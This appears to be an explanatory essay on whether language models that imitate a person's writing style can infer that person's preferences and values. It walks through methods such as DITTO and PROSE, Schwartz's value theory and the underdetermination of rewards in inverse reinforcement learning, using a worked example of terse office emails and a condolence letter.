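# Whether imitating a person's writing style reveals their deeper preferences and values

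## Style, habit, preference and value in a writing sample

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Given a few texts by one person, it can write in roughly that person's style, and developers use this to build assistants that draft emails, letters or articles in their users' names. This is part of a wider effort that researchers call personalisation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes its goal as matching one person's preferences in both content and style. Style is easier to match because it is visible on the page. A reader has to infer what the person wants a text to achieve and what they care about beyond it, and it is unclear how far a writing sample supports those inferences.

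Suppose a person gives a model four emails from work. One confirms a meeting, one asks for a missing figure, one turns down a proposal and one passes on a file. None of them opens with a greeting, and none runs to more than three sentences. The person then asks for a condolence letter to a neighbour whose wife has died. The model has to settle how long the letter should be and how it should begin, and the right answer depends on why the emails are short. At least five explanations fit:

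- The writer respects other people's time and cuts whatever a busy reader would skip. A grieving neighbour has little use for efficiency, so the same concern for the reader could lead to a longer letter.
- The writer was in a hurry that week, in which case the emails have almost no bearing on a letter written at leisure.
- A former employer required short messages, and the writer still keeps to the rule at work.
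- The writer dislikes small talk. The letter should then probably leave out the stock phrases of sympathy, though it need not be short.
- The writer typed all four on a phone.

The four emails are demonstrations, examples of the desired output that the person wrote or edited and from which a model learns. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) also use email as their everyday example in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, which introduces a method for training a model on fewer than ten demonstrations. They point out that the email a person prefers depends on personal style, the task and the reader. In the sample of four, the kind of task and the kind of reader hardly change. All the emails belong to one register, the variety of language a person uses for one kind of occasion, and a condolence letter belongs to another. A model that learned from the office emails would therefore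 need transfer to write the letter, which means using what it learned on one task to act correctly on a different one. This transfer is hindered by a confound, two features that always occur together in the data. Every short text in the sample is also an office text, so nobody can tell from the sample whether the writer is brief everywhere or only at the office.

### Style and habit

Style is how someone says a thing, as distinct from what they say. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), which presents a test of whether models can recognise style, uses this broad "how vs. what" notion and leaves aside the long dispute over a finer definition. *CoCoNUTS* (2025) lists what counts as style: vocabulary, formality, sentence length, the order of arguments, tone, and statistical regularities in word sequences that the author is often unaware of. In the four emails, the missing greeting and the short sentences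 are style, while the meeting time and the refusal of the proposal are content.

Style and content are harder to separate than the definition suggests. Some situations go with both a certain topic and a certain style, so a model that seems to recognise the style may be recognising the topic. The STEL test guards against this by using pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two different styles. A deeper difficulty is that style can be part of the message, which *A Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Perspective for Understanding Style in Text* (2019) illustrates with sets of example sentences. An email confirming a meeting loses nothing without a "Dear Anna", but a condolence letter without a greeting may strike its recipient as cold, and it would then communicate coldness regardless of its wording.

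Habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers through repetition, whether or not the person still wants the result. *What is habit and how can it be used* (Gardner, Rebar and colleagues, 2024) explains that a person who repeats an action in the presence of a cue comes to associate the two, and the cue then automatically triggers an impulse to act. A stronger impulse, such as a firm intention to do otherwise, can still override it. In the example, the cue might be the empty reply window and the action starting to type the first fact. The former employer's rule is the clearest candidate for a habit, since the writer's reason for following it ended when the job did.

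A writer who is brief out of habit may or may not want to be brief. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that context triggers habits directly, without needing an active goal, but that a habit can still align with a goal. Someone who fastens a seatbelt every morning can do so without thinking about safety and still want to be safe. An action can also be only partly habitual. Gardner and colleagues give the example of a person who consciously decides to take a shower and then washes on autopilot. Writing an email is probably similar, in that the writer deliberates over whether to turn down the proposal but types the greeting automatically.

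### Preference and endorsed preference

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a preference, which is what a person selects over something else, from a value, which is what they deem important, and a belief, which is what they take to be true. The person who wrote the emails has a preference about greetings if they would choose an email without "Hi Tom" over the same email with it.

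A preference of this kind may hold for a single task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes "goodness-of-a-kind" preferences from all-things-considered ones. A goodness-of-a-kind preference ranks things as examples of their kind, such as work emails by how good they are as work emails. An all-things-considered preference takes into account everything that matters to the person. The two can differ. Someone may think the three-line version of an email is better as a work email but still prefer, all things considered, to send the friendlier one because the recipient has just joined the team.

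Observers often infer a person's preferences from what they did, without asking them. Economists call these revealed preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that follows revealed preferences from AI that follows instructions, intentions, interests or values. The distinction matters because behaviour can mislead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a click on a link, which may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. Similarly, a sent email shows what a person wrote on one occasion but may not reflect their values.

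An endorsed preference is one the person stands by after reflecting on it. The same four emails could come from an author who, on rereading them together, would say that office email should look exactly like this, or from one who would wince and resolve to write "Hello" from now on.

### Values

Most empirical work on values follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines them as goals that guide how a person lives, some of which matter more to that person than others. It calls these goals "trans-situational", meaning that they apply across many different situations, and this part of the definition matters most for writing samples. Honesty can matter to a person at work, in sport, in politics and among friends, whereas an attitude or a norm usually concerns a specific action or situation. A taste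 for emails without greetings is too narrow to be a value, but consideration for other people is broad enough, and would also apply to the condolence letter.

Schwartz's original theory has ten value types, in four larger groups.

| Group | Value types and their goals |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty, excitement, challenge) |
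| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (status, control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms); tradition (commitment to inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

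The tenth type, hedonism (pleasure for oneself), belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. The types form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The boundaries between them are partly arbitrary, like those between colours, so the 2012 paper divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. It split self-direction, for instance, into independence of thought and independence of action. Data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the finer division. Some later studies use the ten types, and others use the 19.

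People rank their values, and the ranking guides action because almost any act serves some values and works against others. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of churchgoing, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but works against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The same analysis applies to short emails. Someone might write them to save colleagues' time (benevolence), to follow a company rule (conformity) or to get more work done by noon (achievement), but they might also write them because they type on a phone, which serves no particular value.

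Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer a person's priorities from their answers to specific opinion questions, because several values can lie behind one opinion. A respondent who names free speech as the most important goal for the country is presumably tolerant, but might be an intolerant member of a fringe group that fears the government. He writes that anyone who starts from opinions has to ask many questions across many areas of life and search the answers for consistencies that may not be there, and even then may find no clear set of priorities. Four emails from one office provide far less evidence than that, and a missing greeting is weaker evidence than a stated opinion.

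Asking people directly about their values also has limits. Schwartz (2022) notes in *Understanding values* that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action sets two cherished values against each other. Questionnaires are still the usual measure, so when a study reports that a model identified someone's values correctly, it often means that the model agreed with that person's self-description. Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues (2017) write in *Personal values in human life* that personal values reflect what people think and state about themselves.

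Preferences carry some information about values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for all three. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) observe in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the usual way of training models on human feedback treats a deep moral commitment and a surface-level preference as the same kind of signal.

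### Copying an output and inferring an aim

A policy, written π(y|x), gives the probability of each possible output y for a prompt x. A language model is a policy: if one that has learned from the four emails is asked to turn down a proposal, it gives a high probability to "We can't fund this, sorry" and a low one to three paragraphs of regret. A reward function, written r(x, y), scores how good output y is for prompt x by the person's own standards. Roughly, the policy describes how someone behaves, and the reward function describes what they want.

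A model can copy the four emails by adjusting its policy until its outputs resemble them, which does not require explaining why the emails are short. Asked for a condolence letter, a model that only copies would write three sentences with no greeting. A model can instead look for a reward function under which the four emails would have been good choices, then write the letter that scores best under that function. If the function rewards sparing the reader effort, the letter may be warm and fairly long, but if it rewards low word counts, the model will write the same three sentences that copying would have produced.

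Computer scientists call the second procedure inverse reinforcement learning. Gabriel quotes its classic statement as the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed optimal behaviour". The method assumes that the person did what was best, or nearly best, by their own standards, and an email written hastily on a phone between meetings may not meet that assumption. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also points out that a reward function can encode instructions, revealed preferences, better-informed preferences or values, depending on how the model learned it. So a model could recover a perfectly accurate reward function for office email and still have learned only a preference about office email.

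### Three questions about the same four emails

Whether a model "understands" a person from their writing is three separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

A writing sample may not contain the information needed to infer its author's values. If four emails show nothing about how their author treats bereaved people, even a more capable model can't infer it from them. Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with a chatbot over several weeks, then showed them the values a model had inferred from the conversations. One participant said that if she kept talking about her job, the model's impression of her would be based on that alone, and "my job is just a certain part of my life".

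Another question is whether the model extracts the information about the person that the sample contains. This is hard to check because a model can produce a good result without having learned anything about the person. Most language models would write a decent condolence letter, for example, without any of the person's emails. *APM* (2026), a proposal for testing personalisation, argues that the usual evaluations have this problem, since long, polite, cautious answers can score well with no inference about the user, and a model that relies on stereotypes can appear to have personalised its answer without observing the user at all. It proposes assigning preferences to simulated users at random, so that a model can infer them only from the conversation history.

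A person may not endorse what a model finds in their writing. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues noticed that the model's imitation of him began its sentences with filler words. The model had correctly picked up this habit from his messages, but he decided to start his sentences differently in future. Other participants had the opposite experience and said of an answer that they believed it but would never put it that way, so the model had captured their position but not their style.

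There are broadly three views on what the four emails can tell a model about their author. The first is that writing samples reveal preferences, because people choose how they write and their choices show what they want. The second is that one style can serve many different aims, so the emails fit several incompatible explanations of what their author wants. The third is that writing reflects what a person is used to doing more than what they want.

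## The view that writing samples reveal what a person wants

On the first view, a writing sample is a record of revealed preferences. The person who wrote the four office emails could have added a greeting or softened the refusal, but did not. Several personalisation methods rely on this reasoning. The most direct example is DITTO, which Shaikh and colleagues built to learn from a handful of demonstrations.

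### From demonstrations to a reward function

Developers usually teach a model human preferences by showing people pairs of outputs and asking which is better. This takes thousands of answers, more than anyone would give to train their own email assistant. DITTO instead creates comparisons from the person's own writing, by treating every text they wrote as better than whatever the model writes for the same prompt.

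An assumption about the person justifies this step:

π_E = arg max_π E[r(x, y)]

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, r(x, y) is the demonstrator's own reward function, and E[...] is the average over prompts and outputs. "Arg max" picks out the policy with the highest average. In words, the person's way of writing scores at least as well, by the person's own standards, as any other. If that is true, no language model can do better on average, so a demonstration can be assumed to be better than a model's draft when the two are paired. A single draft might still be better than a single demonstration. Shaikh and colleagues accept this because the inequality only has to hold on average, and they found that the assumption worked well enough in practice.

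Training then runs as follows:

1. The model trains briefly on the demonstrations in the ordinary way, by learning to predict their words.
2. It writes several drafts for each demonstration's prompt. With ten drafts per prompt, four emails yield forty comparisons.
3. A preference-learning algorithm makes the demonstrations more probable and the drafts less probable.
4. The changed model writes new drafts, and the cycle repeats.

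Training continues to use old drafts. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons set a demonstration against a current draft, 20% set one against an older draft, and 10% set a newer draft against an older one, on the further assumption that the model improves during training. For the person who wrote the four office emails, an early draft would probably open with "I hope this message finds you well". It would be ranked below an email without a greeting, and the model would become less likely to write that opening.

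The link from this procedure to what the person wants is a formula. Preference training of this kind maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(r(x, y)/α) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = α log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + α log Z(x)

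where x and y are again the prompt and the output, and

- π_ref is the reference model, which in DITTO is the model after step 1;
- π* is the best policy once the penalty counts;
- α sets how heavily the penalty counts;
- Z(x) is the rescaling factor, which depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels out when two outputs answer the same prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the probability of a one-line refusal from 0.001 to 0.1 and lowers that of a long, apologetic one from 0.1 to 0.001. The ratios of new to old probability are 100 and 1/100, and their natural logarithms are about 4.6 and −4.6, so the short refusal has a reward about 9.2α higher than the long one. These rewards come from how much the model's probabilities changed as it learned to write like the person, who didn't score any responses.

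This is the most exact form of the view. If the assumption holds, learning to write like someone is the same as learning what they reward, at least for prompts like those in the training data. However, the formula gives scores for outputs without explaining the person's reasons for those scores.

### Showing and telling

Shaikh and colleagues published their tests in 2024, on models that are now old. The first test used texts by ten students, who had written emails and blog posts on controversial subjects, and ten news writers. The researchers used DITTO to train a separate model on seven texts by each author. GPT-4 then compared two imitations, produced by different methods, with another text by the same author and picked the closer one. It picked DITTO's imitation 77.09% of the time on average, with 82.50% for the news writers and 71.67% for the students. Among the students, DITTO's lead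 over GPT-4 prompted with the same seven texts was not statistically significant.

GPT-4 was a reasonable judge of likeness. Given genuine texts by two students on the same topic, it picked the right author about 82% of the time, so it was responding to more than subject matter. But it judged only likeness, although some students' training prompts asked what they thought of legalising marijuana and the test prompt asked whether the Catholic Church should change. An imitation with the student's tone and the opposite opinion could therefore have won. A matching opinion may have helped, since GPT-4 could compare the imitation with the student's own writing, but the score does not separate opinion from tone.

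The second test is better evidence of what people want because the participants made the choices themselves. Sixteen people each named four of their own email tasks and supplied two demonstrations for two of them, either editing a GPT-4 draft or writing their own. For the other two tasks, they compared pairs of emails from five methods without knowing which method had produced each email.

| Method | Model | What the person supplied | Share of choices won |
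|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | Four demonstrations | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | Four demonstrations | 55.5% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-4 | Four demonstrations | 51.6% |
| The user's own instructions | GPT-4 | A prompt, written and revised by the user | 46.9% |
| No personalisation | GPT-4 | Nothing | 27.3% |

The 46.9% is notable because many of the participants were PhD students who had prompted language models before, and they could revise their instructions after seeing the results. They still liked the emails produced from their own instructions less than the ones DITTO produced after learning from their demonstrations. This suggests that people can show some preferences better than they can state them. The person who wrote the four office emails, for example, would delete "I hope this message finds you well" on sight, but might never think to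 forbid it in advance. Stock phrases like this were the main difference between GPT-4's emails and DITTO's.

The size of the gap is misleading, however, because DITTO retrained a small model, whereas the users' instructions had to steer GPT-4, a stronger model whose style is hard to change. A fairer comparison is between giving GPT-4 demonstrations and giving it instructions. There, demonstrations led by only 51.6% to 46.9%, a difference of six choices out of the 128 in which each method took part. Most of DITTO's advantage probably comes from training the model instead of prompting it. Participants may also have preferred DITTO's output partly because it didn't sound like GPT-4, since they had rewritten much of GPT-4's drafts when they made their demonstrations.

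A smaller experiment compares demonstrations with choices. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of outputs from the untrained model. Training on the 500 labels never produced the behaviour that training on the four demonstrations did. The result comes from one person, so it is only suggestive, but there is a plausible explanation. People can put anything they are able to write into a demonstration, but when they choose between two drafts, they can only rank what the model produced. If both drafts are bland, the choice reveals little about the lively email the person had in mind.

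People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, participants moved across a board of tiles, either to do the task or to show a learner how it worked. Those who were showing it spent more time on the coloured tiles, which the learner was unsure about, and went back over the same ground 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times for those who were just doing it. If people do the same in writing, a deliberate demonstration reflects what the writer wants the learner to notice as well as the writer's habits. In one demonstration from the DITTO experiments, the writer invites lab mates out for "EYE SCREAM" and seems to be making sure that the model picks up the style.

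This supports the view but weakens DITTO's assumption, because a teacher who takes a detour to make something clear is no longer doing the task in the best way, and a learner who treats the detour as part of the task will copy it. DITTO also accepts texts a person has already written, such as the four office emails, and nobody wrote those to teach anything. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an experiment comparing teaching by demonstration with teaching by language, concludes that demonstration is robust but nonspecific, while language conveys more precise information when it succeeds. Demonstrating is easy for the teacher, but the learner has to infer the reason behind the act.

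### Predicting text by modelling its author

DITTO relies on an assumption about the person. A second argument for the view starts from what the model must already be able to do to predict text.

The argument comes from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). People write to achieve things. In Andreas's simplified picture, a person has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces a text. A language model trains only on the texts, which come from millions of people who disagree with one another, but each document is usually coherent because one person wrote it with one purpose. A model will predict the second half of a document better if it infers from the first half what sort of person is writing. So training should push the model to represent, at least roughly, the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a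 text, and to use them to continue it.

Andreas built a toy case to show the mechanism, using an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them without labelling the authors. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that internal state to the average for A-type articles, the model produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The model had learned to identify author types because doing so helped it predict text.

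He found the same pattern in earlier work on real text. Radford and colleagues had trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and one unit inside it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. Fixing that unit at a high value made the model write favourable reviews, and fixing it at a low value made it write hostile ones. Lin and colleagues asked models questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

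If this is right, a model that imitates the four office emails well may have inferred something about who would write them, possibly including what that person wants. The models of 2022 made such inferences imperfectly, and today's much stronger models probably make them better. This gives good reason to doubt that imitation is always just surface copying.

The examples don't fully support the general argument, though. The toy authors differed only in which statements they made, so the model had to identify them by content rather than style. The review unit tracked an attitude to one product on one occasion. In the "Professor Smith" case, the prompt stated that the author wanted to be truthful, so the model did not have to infer this. Andreas says that the experiments show "narrow slices useful for specific tasks" and not general representations of what people believe or want. Learning a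 distinction between authors also improves a model's predictions only if that distinction affects the text. For example, knowing that an author hates small talk, as opposed to being busy, helps only if the two would lead to different words.

### Descriptions that a person can read

Anything DITTO learns about the author is stored in the model's parameters, where nobody can inspect it directly. Other methods describe the author in text, so readers can check whether the description includes any values.

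*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROSE, a method that infers a user's preferences by trial and error. A model attempts the user's writing task, compares the result with what the user wrote, and revises a list of the user's preferences to account for the difference. It repeats this with the revised list for up to five rounds. It then splits the list into single items, checks each against other samples by the same user, and drops those that the samples do not support. PROSE takes the view described in this section as given, since its initial prompt tells the model that preferences lie behind the user's writing and account for its style.

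In the main experiments, the writing samples also revealed what the "users" wanted by construction, because the users were copies of GPT-4o, each given a fixed list of preferences and told to emphasise them heavily. One list included alliteration, a formal tone, intense emotion and the second person. Others included ampersands in place of "and", or the manner of old-time radio. The item closest to an attitude was "be sharply critical", and none was a value. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), which reuses these lists, describes the preferences in writing personalisation as "primarily stylistic".

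Even so, the models recovered the lists only partly. On a scale from 0 (not at all similar) to 4 (extremely similar), the descriptions that PROSE inferred scored 1.49 on average across four models, between "slightly" and "moderately" similar to the truth. The writing was much better, as measured by a separate score from −2 to +2 for how clearly a text showed the user's true preferences. Texts based on PROSE's descriptions averaged 1.07, and texts by a model that had the user's earlier samples in its prompt averaged 1.37. Using both raised the score to 1.49, and the combination beat the samples alone 69.4% of the time in a test with 16 human judges. The models are old and newer ones would surely do better, but a model could imitate a user well without being able to describe accurately what the user wanted.

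In one of the errors, a simulated user had instructions to write in the style of a children's book, along with other instructions about form. From its texts, the model inferred that the user liked to end with a lesson "emphasizing support and teamwork". In a human author, that would look like a sign of benevolence, one of Schwartz's ten value types. The simulated user's instructions included no such value, but children's books tend to end with such lessons.

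In *HyPerAlign*, Gârbacea and Tan (2025) prompt a model for up to ten hypotheses about a real author's personality, values and style, then include those hypotheses in the prompt for generating new text. They used the same students and news writers as Shaikh and colleagues. On the students' texts, GPT-4 prompted with the hypotheses beat DITTO 97% of the time, and Mistral 7B, the model DITTO builds on, did so 67% of the time. These figures are biased towards the method because the judge, another language model, used the same hypotheses as its marking criteria. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledge this and ran a further evaluation in which the judge saw the author's own texts instead.

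The hypotheses are more relevant here than the win rates. Many concern style, such as rhetorical questions, sarcasm or a conversational tone. But according to others, one student "values modernity and progress", another stresses personal freedom and individual rights, and a third values equality and fairness. These are values in roughly Schwartz's sense, so such descriptions do sometimes contain values.

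The values fairly clearly came from the opinions the students expressed in their writing about gender discrimination, gay marriage, the Iraq war and the Catholic Church. A reader who learns that someone favours women priests and same-sex unions can guess that they care about equality without studying their sentence length. For the writer of the ice-cream email, the same method produced no values, only slang, exclamation marks and a humorous tone.

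Two features of the hypotheses count against taking them at face value:

- They can contradict each other. One student comes out as willing to "challenge traditional authority" and also as someone who trusts authority figures and respects their decisions. A person can of course distrust bishops and trust doctors, but the list does not draw that distinction, and a model prompted with it would have to guess which half applies.
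- They can mistake a job for a character. Several of the news writers supposedly value accuracy, on the evidence of formal articles full of names, figures and quotations. Perhaps they do. But news agencies require this of everyone who works for them, just as the former employer in the email example required short messages.

The news writers also show that a method can produce a full description when there is little to find. Gârbacea and Tan asked a model directly about the style and personality of one business news writer. It answered one question by saying that the text had no distinctive style, and did not respond to another. Their method still produced a full list, which they count as a strength. It may be one, since a focus on financial figures is a real feature of the articles. But a method that keeps proposing hypotheses until it has a list will produce one whether or not the text reveals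 anything about the person. The writers never saw their descriptions, and Gârbacea and Tan name having writers check them as future work.

Other designers infer people's values from content. *GRAVITY* (2025), a framework for personalised text, includes "values and beliefs" in each user's profile. To fill these in, it gives a model all of the user's product reviews and asks whether that person would support or oppose statements about religion, politics and similar matters. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which tests personalised research assistants, infers profiles of researchers from papers they have selected, and lists their "positions" separately from their "writing style". A writing sample can therefore reveal values, but in these cases it does so because the author has said something about what matters to them.

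### Writing better than the demonstrator

The most ambitious claim for DITTO is Shaikh and colleagues' theorem that, under a certain condition, the trained model will earn more reward than the demonstrations did, by the person's own standards. This would strongly support the view. A model that only copied someone's hurried emails would reproduce the effects of the hurry. If it had learned what the writer was aiming for, it could produce the email they would have written with more time.

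The condition is

J(π*) − E_D[r] > α KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − α KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)

where J(π*) is the highest attainable reward after the penalty, E_D[r] is the average reward of the demonstrations, π̂ is the trained model, and KL measures how far one policy is from another. Roughly, the model is sure to beat the demonstrations if they left room for improvement and if training has brought it closer to the ideal policy than to its starting point.

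The reward r and the ideal policy π* both depend on the person's true standards, which nobody has measured. The theorem assumes that these standards exist and that the comparisons reflect them, so it cannot show that DITTO has found them. Suppose the four emails are short only because of the old employer's rule. Every comparison will then favour brevity, and the model may "improve" on the demonstrations by writing even shorter emails, which the author never wanted. The theorem is also in some tension with DITTO's starting assumption that the demonstrator's policy is the best possible. If that assumption is true, no model can beat the policy on average, and a model can at most beat the few texts in the sample.

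Shaikh and colleagues can fairly answer most of this criticism by saying that they set out to align a model with a specific task and a user's style, and never claimed to read anyone's values. They describe preferences shown through demonstrations as "local", because people give them in specific domains, and they leave open how a larger number of them would affect a model's general behaviour. The user study met their aim, since people who supplied four emails got further emails that they preferred to the alternatives.

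Participants chose between emails for tasks they had named themselves, so their choices only support conclusions about their taste in emails of that kind. The paper introduces r(x, y) as "the objective of a single individual", which could be read as everything the person wants, but that reading is broader than the paper's claim. The study did not test whether the r inferred from these choices would be any guide to what the same person wants in a condolence letter.

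## The view that the same style fits many different aims

A reward function inferred from someone's office emails may not show what they want in a condolence letter. Mathematically, many reward functions would lead to exactly the same emails, and some of those would lead to different letters. This is called underdetermination, which means that the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations. Most of the theory about this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers have faced it from the start.

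### Many rewards for one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out which reward functions would make an observed behaviour optimal, found that there are many, and called this problem "degeneracy".

Their condition applies to someone who moves between a fixed set of states and chooses an action in each. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

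(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

where

- R lists the reward for each state;
- P_π holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed behaviour π, and P_a holds the same probabilities for action a;
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less;
- (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, in which I is the identity matrix, is the total reward the person can expect from each state onwards.

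Keeping to the observed behaviour must bring at least as much reward as departing from it once and then returning.

If a reward function is zero everywhere, or any other constant, then all behavior is optimal because every course of action brings the same reward. Whatever a person does is therefore optimal if they don't care what happens. If two reward functions each make the same behavior optimal, so does their sum. For example, if a love of brevity and a concern for the reader would each make a short email the best choice, so would any mixture of the two.

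Writing a single text is simpler than moving between states because it is one decision. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for inferring the objective behind a language model's outputs, treats the prompt as the state and the text as the action. The condition then requires only that the text someone wrote scores at least as high as any other text for the same prompt. A constant reward would mean that the person who wrote the four emails does not mind how an office email reads and would have been just as happy with four long ones.

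Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out constant rewards, whose margin is zero. But if a reward for brevity and a reward for concern for the reader give the same margin, it doesn't rule out either.

### Three writers who send the same emails

We can show how this happens by scoring each text 1 or 0 on brevity, B, and on considerateness, C. Suppose that a short office email scores 1 on both, since colleagues are busy, and a long one scores 0 on both. A three-line condolence letter scores 1 on B but 0 on C, and a full-page letter scores 0 on B and 1 on C.

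Now take three writers. One cares only about brevity and has the reward function 2B, one cares only about considerateness and has 2C, and one cares about both equally and has B + C. People don't always choose what they like best, so the calculation also needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. A common one is the logistic rule:

P(short) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(short) − r(long)))

If the two texts have equal rewards, the writer picks each with probability 0.50. As the difference in reward grows, the probability of picking the text with the higher reward approaches 1.

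| Reward function | Short office email | Short condolence letter |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2C | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| B + C | 0.88 | 0.50 |

At the office, the short email's reward is higher by 2 under all three reward functions, so all three writers send short emails 88% of the time. The probability of four short emails in a row is about 0.60 for each writer. Four short emails are some evidence against a constant reward, which would give them a probability of only 0.06. A thousand more emails would confirm the 88% rate very precisely, but they would be just as likely from any of the three writers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this limit applies to every method. If two reward functions produce the same behaviour, the data look the same under both, and no estimator can tell them apart.

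Any reward function aB + bC with a + b = 2 gives the same office emails as the three writers' functions. One example is 5B − 3C, which describes someone who dislikes being considerate and would send a short condolence letter more than 99.9% of the time. Office emails determine only the sum of the two weights, so they cannot be used to predict the letter, which depends only on the difference.

One long condolence letter changes this. The writer who cares about considerateness (2C) would produce such a letter with probability 0.88, and the one who cares about brevity (2B) with probability 0.12, so the letter favours 2C over 2B by about 7.4 to 1. If all three reward functions were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are now 59% for 2C, 33% for B + C and 8% for 2B. It therefore matters more whether a model's texts include a situation in which the candidate aims conflict than how many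 texts it has.

Even so, other explanations also fit the letter. Suppose a fourth writer follows custom, writing short emails at work and long letters to the bereaved. This writer behaves like the considerate one in both situations, although in Schwartz's terms the fourth writer acts from conformity and the considerate one from benevolence. To tell them apart, an observer would need a case where custom and consideration conflict, such as a new colleague who needs a long explanation in an office where everyone writes tersely.

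The calculation also assumes that the writer thinks short emails are considerate. Someone who sent short emails despite believing that colleagues enjoy a chat would have different aims. A writer's circumstances can also be mistaken for aims. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out part of the situation, the person's beliefs and constraints can get mixed into the learned reward. If the model leaves out the fact that the author typed the four emails on a phone, the effect of the small keyboard would be recorded as a liking for brevity.

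### How much a task matters

Economists have studied the same problem in their models of choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, point out that there is always a trivial solution, which is to use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. In the office example, this gives a short email a reward of about −0.13 and a long one about −2.13. The gap is 2, as before, so the fit is perfect, but these numbers only restate how often the person writes short emails. Any model that imitates someone well can supply a reward function this way, and DITTO's formula does much the same when it calculates rewards from changes in probability. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model has found the person's reasons.

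The logarithms differ from 2B by the same amount, 2.13, for the short email and the long one. This is an instance of a general rule. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt x but not on the text y, and define a new reward function

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Under the logistic rule, c(x) appears in the rewards of both texts, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With many possible texts, it multiplies the weight of each by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, so the policy doesn't change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the kind of training that DITTO builds on, proves that reward functions related in this way predict the same comparisons and have the same best policy. This is convenient for training a model to write, because any of these reward functions will work.

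Demonstrations cannot show how much a person cares about one task relative to another. This is a serious gap for learning what someone values, because importance across situations is central to Schwartz's definition of values. Suppose we add 100 to the reward of every condolence letter, regardless of length. The result might describe a person who cares more about comforting a neighbour than about a year of office mail. If we subtract 100 instead, it might describe someone who would pay to avoid writing the letter. Both people would write the same letter once they sat down to do it. An assistant deciding whether to remind its user about an overdue condolence letter would therefore learn nothing useful from the user's texts. It would need to see choices between tasks, such as which message the user answered first.

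Differences in reward within each task remain, but they show whether a writer cares more about the length of a letter than the length of an email only if the writer chooses equally carefully in both cases. A careful writer with mild preferences can produce the same mix of texts as a careless one with strong preferences. Under the logistic rule, a reward gap of 2 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 20 for someone whose choices are ten times as erratic. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes this trade-off between the size of rewards and the amount of noise.

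### Separating wants from mistakes

All of this assumes that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. The behaviour is then

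π = p(R)

An observer sees only π and has to split it into p and R. Many different splits fit the four emails:

- The author wants to be considerate and is reasonably good at it.
- The author wants nothing in particular, and the planner produces these emails whatever the reward function is.
- The author wants to write exactly these emails, word for word, and therefore never makes a mistake.
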